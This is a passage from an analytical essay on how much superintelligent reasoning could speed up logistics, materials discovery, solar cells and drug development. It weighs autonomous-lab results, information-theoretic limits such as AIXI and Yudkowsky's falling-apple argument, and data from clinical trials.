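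In 2023 Amazon divided its American network into eight regions, each meant to fill most orders from its own stock, and said that parcels then travelled 19% fewer miles to reach customers. If that figure is right, redesigning a network can save far more distance than further improvements to the best routing software could. But the figure comes from Amazon itself, and the change depended on a huge number of warehouses that the company had already built.

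Nobody can compute a lower bound for redesign in general, because nobody can list all the ways of getting people what they want. Redesign can probably save far more on some goods than on others, since a film can be sent as a file while cement has to be physically moved. Routing benchmarks can't measure these savings.

Independent audits could measure how much better planning can still save. An operator could randomly assign depots to two groups, giving one only better routes and letting a planner also change the stock, packaging, vans and warehouses in the other. Auditors would then compare the cost per parcel over several years, including everything the redesigned depots had to build. UPS could have run the routing half of this test while it expanded ORION from 268 drivers in 2011 to 55,000 in 2016. If redesign saved only a few per cent more than rerouting after its costs, even a perfect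 planner would do little to lower the cost of moving goods. If it repeatedly saved 20% or 30%, the main limit would be how fast people and machines could rebuild the network.

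## Materials science: designing faster than anyone can make and test

In racing and logistics, people gained much more by changing their equipment than by using the same equipment better. New equipment often depends on new materials, such as rubber that grips harder or a battery that takes a van further. If a superintelligence could find the right material by thought alone, it could quickly raise the limits on many other activities. But if each promising material must still be made in a furnace and tested for years, faster thinking would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

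### From an idea to a product

A new material usually goes through six steps:

1. Someone proposes a structure, meaning which atoms it contains and how they are arranged.
2. A computer estimates whether the structure is stable.
3. A laboratory synthesises the material, often by mixing powders and heating them.
4. Researchers characterise the product, which means finding out what they made and measuring its properties.
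5. Engineers scale up from a few grams, or a sample the size of a fingernail, to factory quantities.
6. Manufacturers qualify the material by testing whether it works safely for as long as customers need it.

The second step tests stability by comparing energies. A compound is stable if no other compound or mixture of compounds made from the same atoms has less energy. Suppose a compound with equal parts of A and B has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom, and an equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂ has −0.95. The compound is lower by 0.05, so it should not break up into that mixture. If someone then finds another arrangement of the same atoms at −1.02, the first compound no longer counts as stable. The calculation usually assumes absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the compound.

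Researchers normally compute these energies with density functional theory, an approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons that can take hours for one crystal. A neural network trained on the results can make a rough estimate in a fraction of a second.

### Candidates have become cheap

Google DeepMind used this shortcut on a huge scale in its GNoME project, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. GNoME made many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network picked out the promising ones, density functional theory checked them, and the results became further training data for the network. Over several rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known materials,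 and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another. Earlier work had identified about 48,000 stable crystals.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which is good evidence for its stability predictions. But when the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024, they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use.

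Given a desired property, Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines it towards a structure with that property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, used it to design materials with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators in Shenzhen synthesised one of the resulting candidates, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in a 2025 preprint that this compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. If so, the experiment is evidence that MatterGen can retrieve a suitable known compound, but not that it can invent a new one.

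General-purpose AI models can now do much of this work too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs a difficult simulation method from start to finish. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials' own benchmark, models search for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would let engineers stack memory directly on top of processors without overheating them. All seven models tested found candidates that passed the computer checks, and the best averaged four per run, but only one candidate in total had a plausible synthesis route. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but the result fits a pattern in which the first two steps have sped up far more than the third.

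### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was an attempt to speed up synthesis and characterisation. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab worked from a list of compounds that computers had predicted to be stable or very nearly so. Models trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways of making each one. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. If less than half of a product was the intended compound, the software proposed another recipe.

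According to Chemistry World, the team originally reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. Critics soon disputed whether the compounds were new and whether the team had identified them correctly.

The identification relied on X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms. An unfamiliar pattern may come from a new material or from two known crystals mixed together, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. But elements often share positions at random,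 and chemists already knew many of the resulting mixed compounds.

In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked 40 of the reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The argument over what the robots had made in 17 days took more than two years.

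The corrected result is still impressive. The A-Lab made 36 of 57 compounds it had never tried to make before, though many samples contained a lot of by-product. It tried 353 recipes, about ten for each compound it obtained, and 30% of them worked. For the compounds on this list, the predicted margin of stability was not clearly related to whether the A-Lab succeeded, so a better score in step two was little help in choosing what to attempt in step three.

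Slow reactions contributed to 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures to make a compound. The researchers reground some of those samples by hand and heated them further, which produced two more of the compounds. Other attempts failed because an ingredient evaporated or the product turned to glass. Three of the predictions were probably wrong, so more laboratory work would not have produced those compounds.

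At 57 attempts in 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. Since 310 such laboratories could do it in one year, the delay is not a fixed physical limit. Better judgement about which crystals to attempt could shorten it at far lower cost than building more laboratories, because most of the crystals are probably not worth making.

### Skipping experiments by reasoning

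The A-Lab also shows how reasoning can replace an experiment. Mixed powders tend to react two at a time, so a recipe with four ingredients is a chain of reactions between pairs. The A-Lab recorded 88 of these paired reactions. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the software could infer the remaining reactions from the earlier result and skip the new recipe. Szymanski and colleagues found that this could remove up to 80% of the possible recipes when many ingredients lead to the same intermediates.

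The records also helped the software choose better recipes. One target, a calcium iron phosphate, formed poorly because the ingredients first turned into two compounds whose further reaction released little energy, only 8 millielectronvolts per atom. The software found a route through a different intermediate compound, whose further reaction released 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

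But 30 of the 36 successes came from the initial recipes, which imitated published ones. The follow-up method produced the other six, which the initial recipes had failed to make at all. The 80% reduction is also a best case, and it applies only to the search for a recipe.

### The laboratories of 2025 and 2026

The A-Lab group has since built a second laboratory inside sealed gloveboxes, for materials that air or moisture would ruin. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions and could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. The lab made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025. Humans designed the first 77, and AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed nearly all the rest. One agent looked for odd results and proposed explanations to test, while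 another looked for general patterns.

A sample counted as a success if it was mostly the intended type of crystal and its conductivity exceeded 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. None of the initial human-guided samples succeeded. The agents' first 75 samples included one success, and their last 75 included four. Fei and colleagues call this a roughly fourfold improvement, but the counts are small. If five successes fell at random among those 150 samples, at least four would land in the later group about 18% of the time.

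The agents' reasoning was sensible, and one case suggests how it could save tests. After a compound containing iron conducted unexpectedly well, an agent designed a follow-up to find out why. The result suggested that adding extra metal opened gaps through which lithium could move. Another agent tried the same approach with manganese, which is chemically similar, and conductivity rose about 31-fold. This was a fairly quick rediscovery, since other researchers had already reported a similar manganese compound.

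The highest conductivity in the campaign was 0.144. In 2020, chemists had reported about 1.5 for a scandium compound from the same family. The comparison is indirect, because the agents were exploring a wide range of mixtures rather than refining the best known one, but the gap does mean that the campaign produced no obvious candidate for a better battery.

This laboratory had two physical limits, its furnaces and its instruments. Heating takes 21 hours, while preparing a sample and readying it for X-rays takes little more than an hour. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, the laboratory can heat at most about 14 samples a day, however quickly the agents think. It averaged fewer than seven, so better scheduling might have doubled its output, but only more furnaces could have raised it much further. The agents also often attributed differences in conductivity to how metal atoms were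 ordered in the crystal, which none of the laboratory's instruments could measure. A more intelligent agent with the same instruments might have found a better indirect test, but it would still have had to guess more often than one with better equipment.

Other groups report needing very few experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery material. In 18 experiments, they produced highly crystalline films and found that growth worked best between 650 and 690 °C, just past an abrupt threshold. They also wrote an explanation of the process and revised it as results came in. If such explanations carry over to the next material, they could save far more tests than a record of the best settings would.

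Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University grows semiconductors a few atoms thick. His students expected to spend months finding the right furnace settings. According to 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, an interview on a Chinese science news site, an AI model chose settings from the literature and the details of the laboratory's own equipment, and the crystals grew at the first attempt. The model needed those local details because, as Wang's group had found, published settings often depend on a particular furnace or on the habits of the people using it. We can learn little from one success about how often the method fails, but this kind of time saving would matter if it turned out to be common.

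Autonomous laboratories still need people, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), a review of the field, finds that high-temperature work, complex processing and multistep manufacturing remain hard to automate. None of these campaigns has reported a material in commercial use. Investors seem to agree that laboratories are the scarce input. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million of initial funding to build autonomous laboratories.

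### Bigger samples and longer tests

A good sample is a long way from a product. Solar cells are a good example because independent institutes measure record cells of every size. The figures below are from pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), which reports on a standard set of tables. Efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy that a cell turns into electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that can form thin films, and a tandem cell stacks a perovskite on silicon.

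| Material | Best cell | Large module | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 6% |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) | 31% |
| Tandem | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 16% |

The best perovskite cell nearly matches the best silicon cell in efficiency, but it is smaller than a grain of rice. A larger cell needs a film that is even and free of holes throughout, so a researcher can't just pick the best spot. Manufacturers have had decades to solve such problems for silicon. AI could help them do the same for perovskites faster, for example by monitoring and adjusting the coating process, but they would still have to run the production line to learn what goes wrong.

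Qualification takes longest for materials that have to last. Solar panels often carry warranties of 25 years or more, and manufacturers can't wait that long to sell them, so a standard test keeps panels at 85 °C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 °C increase. Going from 25 °C to 85 °C would then make panels age 64 times faster, and 1,000 hours would correspond to roughly seven years. But this works only if heat speeds up the same damage that panels suffer outdoors. A material might pass the test and later fail because of sunlight or cold nights. Better reasoning could lead to more revealing tests, but researchers would still have to check them against panels that had aged outdoors.

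Qualification also delayed materials designed with computers long before current AI systems. Around 2000, the American company QuesTek began work on Ferrium S53, a corrosion-resistant steel for aircraft landing gear. The steel first flew about ten years later. Such testing is partly meant to convince other people. An air force might accept fewer tests from a designer with an excellent record, but it could lose an aircraft to a mistake.

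### How many tests can good reasoning save?

Suppose a material takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for making and testing. By Amdahl's law, instant design alone would cut the project to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the rounds of making and testing, the project would take four years, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

| Test rounds saved | Time with instant design | Speed-up |
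|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 1.25x |
| Half | 4 years | 2.5x |
| 80% | 1.6 years | 6.25x |
| 90% | 0.8 years | 12.5x |

Even instant design would make materials development only 25% faster, so design speed matters little to the disagreement over how much AI will speed up the process. People who expect a tenfold speedup must expect AI to eliminate seven out of every eight test rounds or make the rounds much shorter.

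A real project suggests that design may already take much less than a fifth of the time. In work announced in 2024, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates for a battery electrolyte to 18 with about 80 hours of computing. By Microsoft's account, reaching a working prototype took roughly nine months. Instant computing would have saved only about 1% of that time, though the screening presumably avoided many failed experiments.

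The speed-up also depends on which tests reasoning can remove. Suppose the eight years consist of three spent finding a composition and a recipe, two on scale-up and three on endurance tests. Removing 80% of the search for a recipe, the A-Lab's best case, would save 2.4 years. If design were also instant, the project would take 5.6 years, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to improve scale-up and endurance testing, where there is far less evidence that it helps.

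Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. A furnace that holds six samples takes just as long with three. The pace depends on the number of *rounds*, meaning sets of experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An agent might finish sooner by running more experiments, if it tested twenty possibilities at once instead of five at a time. So extra furnaces and better reasoning can partly substitute for each other, but neither can make a six-week ageing test finish in a day.

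The argument for expecting much less testing is that much of it today is trial and error, which would have taken Wang's students months. This seems right for recipes, where thousands of published experiments contain patterns nobody has had time to put together. It is less convincing for durability, because long-term failures are rarer in the literature and companies often keep them secret.

### Solar cells: a hard ceiling and a way past it

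Even unlimited testing can't push a material past what physics allows. In solar cells, physicists can calculate that ceiling.

Photons in sunlight have different amounts of energy. A solar cell material has a *band gap*, the minimum energy a photon needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through. Those with more energy can free an electron, but the excess is lost as heat. Silicon's band gap is 1.12 electronvolts, so a 2.5-electronvolt photon delivers at most 1.12 electronvolts and loses at least 55% of its energy. A wider gap wastes less energy from each absorbed photon but lets more photons through. No design can entirely prevent some freed electrons from falling back and emitting light.

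William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out the best compromise in 1961. Under ordinary sunlight, the Shockley–Queisser limit is about 33.7% for a cell with an ideal band gap and a single junction (the boundary inside a cell that separates the charges). Silicon's limit is 29.4%, according to a calculation cited in *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020), partly because freed electrons in silicon also lose energy to other charges without giving off light.

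The Chinese manufacturer LONGi has come very close to this limit. Casey (2026), in *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*, reports the company's third record of the year, which a German institute certified in September. An efficiency of 28.29% is 96% of the maximum possible for silicon. LONGi's record in November 2022 was 26.81%, so it has gained almost 1.5 percentage points in less than four years and has only 1.1 left to gain. A superintelligent designer of silicon cells could raise their output by no more than 4%.

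Engineers can get past the limit by stacking two materials. In a tandem cell, a perovskite with a wider band gap sits on top and absorbs the more energetic photons, while the rest pass through to the silicon. If the perovskite's gap is 1.68 electronvolts, the 2.5-electronvolt photon delivers up to 1.68 instead of 1.12. LONGi (2026) puts the limit for this combination at up to 43%.

| Cell | Record in late 2026 | Limit | Most that output could still rise |
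|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon alone | 28.29% | 29.4% | 4% |
| Perovskite on silicon | 35.5% | 43% | 21% |

In November 2023, a LONGi silicon-perovskite tandem cell reached 33.9% efficiency, becoming the first of its kind to beat the Shockley–Queisser limit for a single junction, according to a company release carried by AAP. By July 2026 the record was 35.5%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. The Shockley–Queisser limit still applies to each junction, but a stack of junctions has a higher limit, which rises as layers are added. With infinitely many layers and strongly concentrated sunlight, it would be 86.8%. Four-layer cells had already reached 47.6% under concentrated light by 2022, but they cost too much for ordinary roofs.

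The history of tandem cells partly supports both sides. Engineers had the idea of stacking cells in the 1950s, so for decades they lacked a cheap material for the top layer rather than insight. But a chemist had already described suitable perovskites in 1978, and nobody published a solar cell made from one until 2009. A superintelligence that had read everything might well have made the connection much earlier. It would then have had to make large films without defects and keep them working for 25 years, problems that engineers are still working on.

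### Experiments per useful material

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to measure whether the number of experiments needed for each useful material falls as AI models improve. Existing figures don't show whether it does. The first A-Lab tried about ten recipes for every compound it made, but that count includes compounds nobody wanted. The second needed 75 of its agents' samples for one success at the start and about 19 per success at the end, but the agents also had much more data by then, so the improvement might have come from the data alone, or from chance.

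A fair comparison would change only the model. Several generations of AI, experienced chemists and a simple optimisation program would all get the same laboratory, starting data and targets. Researchers would decide in advance what counts as a useful material, including how large a sample has to be and how long it has to last. They should choose problems whose answers aren't in any model's training data, and have another laboratory check what each product is. They should count rounds of experiments as well as samples, since the number of rounds determines how long development takes.

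If successive generations of models needed 40, 15 and then five rounds of testing for each useful material, better reasoning could still speed up materials science a lot, and a tenfold gain would look realistic. If the number of rounds stayed at 20 while the models kept improving at everything else, the remaining tests would be needed to find facts that the models couldn't work out. More intelligence would then add little, and progress would depend on building more furnaces and finding faster ways to age samples.

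## How far reasoning can stand in for missing data

Good judgement can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs, but not to zero. In simple cases, information theory gives the exact minimum, which is often far below the number people run.

### Twenty questions

Suppose one of a million water samples is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. Mixing drops from half the samples and testing the mixture is much faster, because either result clears half a million samples at once. Repeating this with half of the remaining samples each time finds the contaminated one in 20 tests, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

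No method can reliably identify one of *N* equally likely hypotheses with fewer than log₂ *N* yes-or-no answers. Each answer splits the remaining hypotheses into two groups, and an unlucky answer leaves the larger group, which contains at least half of them.

Pooling samples in the best possible way, instead of testing them one at a time, makes the tester about 25,000 times more efficient, but even a superintelligence would still need 20 tests. All 20 can run at the same time. If the tester numbers the samples in binary, the first test can pool every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on.

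Real investigations differ from this example in several ways:

- Noise makes each answer worth less. If one answer in nine is wrong at random, an answer carries about half as much information and the minimum rises to about 40. If 40% are wrong, it rises to nearly 700. At 50%, no number of answers helps.
- Unequal priors can lower the average. Suppose one sample came from a suspicious well and has a 50% chance of being the contaminated one. Testing it first settles the matter half the time, and otherwise 20 more tests are needed, so the average is 11.
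- Richer measurements carry more information. An instrument with 1,000 distinguishable readings could in principle pick out one of a million hypotheses in two measurements, but only if different hypotheses predict different readings.

The bound also assumes that someone can run a test that answers the perfect question. A tester can pool water samples, but nobody can mix half a million candidate drugs and give them to one patient.

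### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that scientists are much more like the person testing samples one at a time than the one asking perfect questions. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, timed so that the changes reach Earth in sequence. They stop after a month and a half, when they have sent 4,194,304 bits.

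People notice that the bits form a grid, and after years of work many believe it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders live so slowly that the pictures are successive frames of a film to them. Humans eventually work out the senders' psychology, get access to their internet and have machines built in their world. The senders experience all this as three days.

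Yudkowsky accepts that there is a bound on what can be inferred from data, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He objects to the assumption that this bound must be close to what people achieve. In principle, four million bits can single out one hypothesis from 2^4,000,000, a number more than 1.2 million digits long. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

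In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist disputed the claim that webcam footage would be enough. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing. A webcam also can't detect the effects that distinguish one theory of gravity from another. Two apples half a metre apart would pull each other only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and any breeze would move them much further. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kg and an enclosure that kept out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The post's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without any such law of gravity.

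Yudkowsky's claim was more modest than the one the physicist attacks, since he wrote that general relativity might not be the *leading* hypothesis. A commenter on the post adds that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall, so the frames give no reason to prefer Newton's. Reasoning can therefore identify the right theory as a candidate from very little data, but ruling out its rivals takes an observation for which the theories make different predictions.

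In 1854, Bernhard Riemann described the geometry that Einstein later used in general relativity, and by 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein finished his theory in 1915. A much better reasoner might have finished it decades earlier, but would still have needed the telescope records.

### The most data-efficient agent possible

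AIXI is a formal version of Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, and Genewein and colleagues use it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It treats every computer program that could produce its observations as a hypothesis about the world. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler worlds start out more likely. Observations then shift weight towards the programs that predicted them. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the remaining possibilities, so it runs an experiment when it expects the knowledge gained to increase its total reward.

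A simple case shows how little data such an agent could need. Suppose the world follows fixed rules that fit into a 1,000-bit program. The agent gives this program a starting weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and at every step it predicts whatever the programs with most of the weight predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Since the true program is never eliminated, the remaining weight can't fall below 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the agent can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it watches. Genewein and colleagues report that AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable worlds.

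This supports Yudkowsky for anything with a short description, as the basic laws of physics seem to have, but less so in biology. The human genome has about three billion letters, many of them there by accident, and an agent that knew all of physics would still have to read them. It would also have to observe the contents of a warehouse or the prejudices of a customer.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Computable approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues write that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. So although AIXI is good evidence that people are far from the limit on learning from data, it doesn't show how much closer a real machine could get.

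Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the text limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Nobody has run this experiment, and the result might depend heavily on whether the model could make its own observations.

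### Tasks that nobody has recorded

Yudkowsky's argument is about using data better. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most tasks have hardly any relevant data to use. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed expects that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would score higher and higher on tests without learning to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's.

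Reed observes that current AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programmers leave behind their actual work, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. For most other jobs, people have written descriptions, commentary and advice, but have left no record of each step. Reed compares training a model on such text to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He writes that there is "no Github" for negotiating with the Houthis or winning a knife fight.

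Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia by fewer than 200 people, has almost no presence online. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model only a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and the model learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Aycock and colleagues later found that models given such a book gain nearly all their skill from its example translations, which are records of the task being done, and very little from its explanations of the grammar.

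Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI companies could simulate the missing practice. The first is that the systems couldn't tell whether they were improving. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test, even though programming is comparatively easy to check. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that a simulator can't contain information about what customers want, because that information doesn't exist until they choose between real products at real prices. Reed's example is *Twilight Imperium*, a 12-hour board game for which he prepares for weeks. His plans are useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he imagined.

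Reed also considers the objection that AI could become far more *sample-efficient*, meaning that it would learn more from each example. He answers that past gains seem to have come largely from better data rather than better algorithms, and that efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. The second answer is too strong. Experience with one task usually helps with another, which is why a good lawyer who has never negotiated a ceasefire would still do it better than a child. In terms of the contaminated samples example, related experience changes the priors and so leaves fewer questions to ask.

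Continual learning would be another way to cope with missing data. A system that learned on the job at least as quickly as the best humans would not need to know everything before it started. Reed replies that researchers inside a data centre couldn't develop such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems to me his weakest answer, or at least the one most open to experiment, because a data centre can provide many unfamiliar problems, including newly invented games and old scientific datasets with the conclusions removed. However, it can't easily provide people who react to what the system does.

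If Reed is right, AI has to learn most skills by being used, which he expects to be laborious and expensive. He doesn't think this makes superintelligence impossible. It may not take long, since Genewein and colleagues point out that AI could learn from interactions with millions or billions of people. Reed also accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors. His argument applies mainly to a system that tries to become good at everything before anyone uses it.

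### Unused, missing and slow data

Yudkowsky and Reed are largely talking about different data, and biology has plenty of both kinds, plus another that neither of them emphasises.

*Unused* data already exist, but nobody has drawn the conclusion from them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to certain features of the blood, while other papers reported that fish oil changed those features. Hardly anyone had connected the two, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial three years later found some benefit. A superintelligence could start collecting results like this immediately.

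*Missing* data are facts that nobody has measured but somebody could measure now, such as how a new molecule affects each of the thousands of proteins in a human cell. Here, as in materials science, good reasoning reduces the number of measurements needed, and better laboratories speed them up.

*Slow* data don't exist until time has passed. Nobody can know today whether a drug started this morning will prevent a heart attack in 2036. Researchers could look for an early sign instead, but they would have to check it against the real outcome, as with accelerated tests of solar panels.

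### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest whose organisers held back newly measured structures, its median error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with nearly three ångströms for the next-best team.

AlphaFold, which people often cite as proof that AI can replace experiments, was itself trained on decades of experimental results. It learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven. Measuring those structures again would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each. With that training, AlphaFold did replace experiments in one sense. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand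 times as many as laboratories had ever measured.

AlphaFold also used data that biologists had collected for other purposes. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often has to be balanced by a mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore gives clues about which parts touch. Biologists had known of this effect since the 1990s, but AlphaFold extracted far more information from it. Its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

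AlphaFold shows what better reasoning can do with unused data once people have collected enough of it. No one knows whether a superintelligence could have predicted structures as well from only 17,000 known ones, or 1,700. Because physics determines how proteins fold, an agent with enough computing power might need very few.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drugs are a harder test, because a molecule can have the intended shape and still do nothing for the patient. A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials. The durations in the table are averages for 2011–2020 from the trade association BIO, which adds 1.3 years for regulatory review.

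| Phase | Main question | Average duration | Usual success rate | AI-designed drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe? | 2.3 years | About 50% | 75–90% |
| II | Does it work in patients? | 3.6 years | About 40% | About 40% |
| III | Does a large trial confirm it? | 3.3 years | Not compared | Too few results |

In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Meier, Markey and van Langen examined about two dozen AI-discovered molecules for the Boston Consulting Group. According to ProMarket, they found that 80–90% passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well.

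The samples are small, but the advantage in Phase I is probably not luck. If the true success rate were 50%, the chance of at least 20 of 24 drugs passing would be less than one in a thousand. The advantage would also get more drugs through Phase II. About 20 of every 100 ordinary drugs that enter trials do so now, and about 34 would with an 85% success rate in Phase I. Companies would have to run 85 Phase II trials instead of 50, but they would run fewer trials in total for each drug that got through Phase II.

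These trials are weak evidence that AI can't work out what causes disease, though it may be true that it can't, even if it can design safe molecules, for which chemists have plenty of data. Roland notes that the largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew. In such cases, researchers hadn't used AI to work out whether acting on the target would treat the disease, which is what Phase II tests. The drugs also date from several years ago, when AI was much less capable.

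Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is more informative because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs, by blocking the enzyme TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a molecule ready for the final tests before human trials took roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years.

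After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, 71 patients took part in a Phase IIa trial. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. Trials of the drugs already approved for this disease typically lasted a year. Insilico's AI can't shorten such trials, because the scarring progresses slowly and varies a lot between patients.

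Even if every project did three to five years of early research in 18 months, as this one did, drug development would be only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, because trials and review would still take 10.5 years. A larger speed-up would require shorter trials, which Amodei expects when drugs work much better. But Roland reports that total development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials were slow to enrol patients.

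No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib could be the first, depending on whether it counts as AI-designed, since its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, against 14% for Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. Better design helped, but Sotyktu's trials had already shown that the target was worth pursuing, and Takeda still tested its own drug in nearly 3,000 people.

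### Holding the data fixed

The most direct way to find out how far reasoning can replace data is to look for improvements in skill in fields where people collected little new data. AI companies usually improve their models and enlarge their datasets at the same time, so ordinary progress doesn't show how much each contributes.

With proteins, it would be fairly easy to separate the effect of better reasoning from that of more data. Researchers could train each new generation of AI on the same structures, say those measured before 2000, and score it on structures that laboratories haven't published yet, then repeat the test with a tenth of the data. If newer systems needed far fewer structures to reach AlphaFold's accuracy, Yudkowsky would be right that people had left most of the evidence unused.

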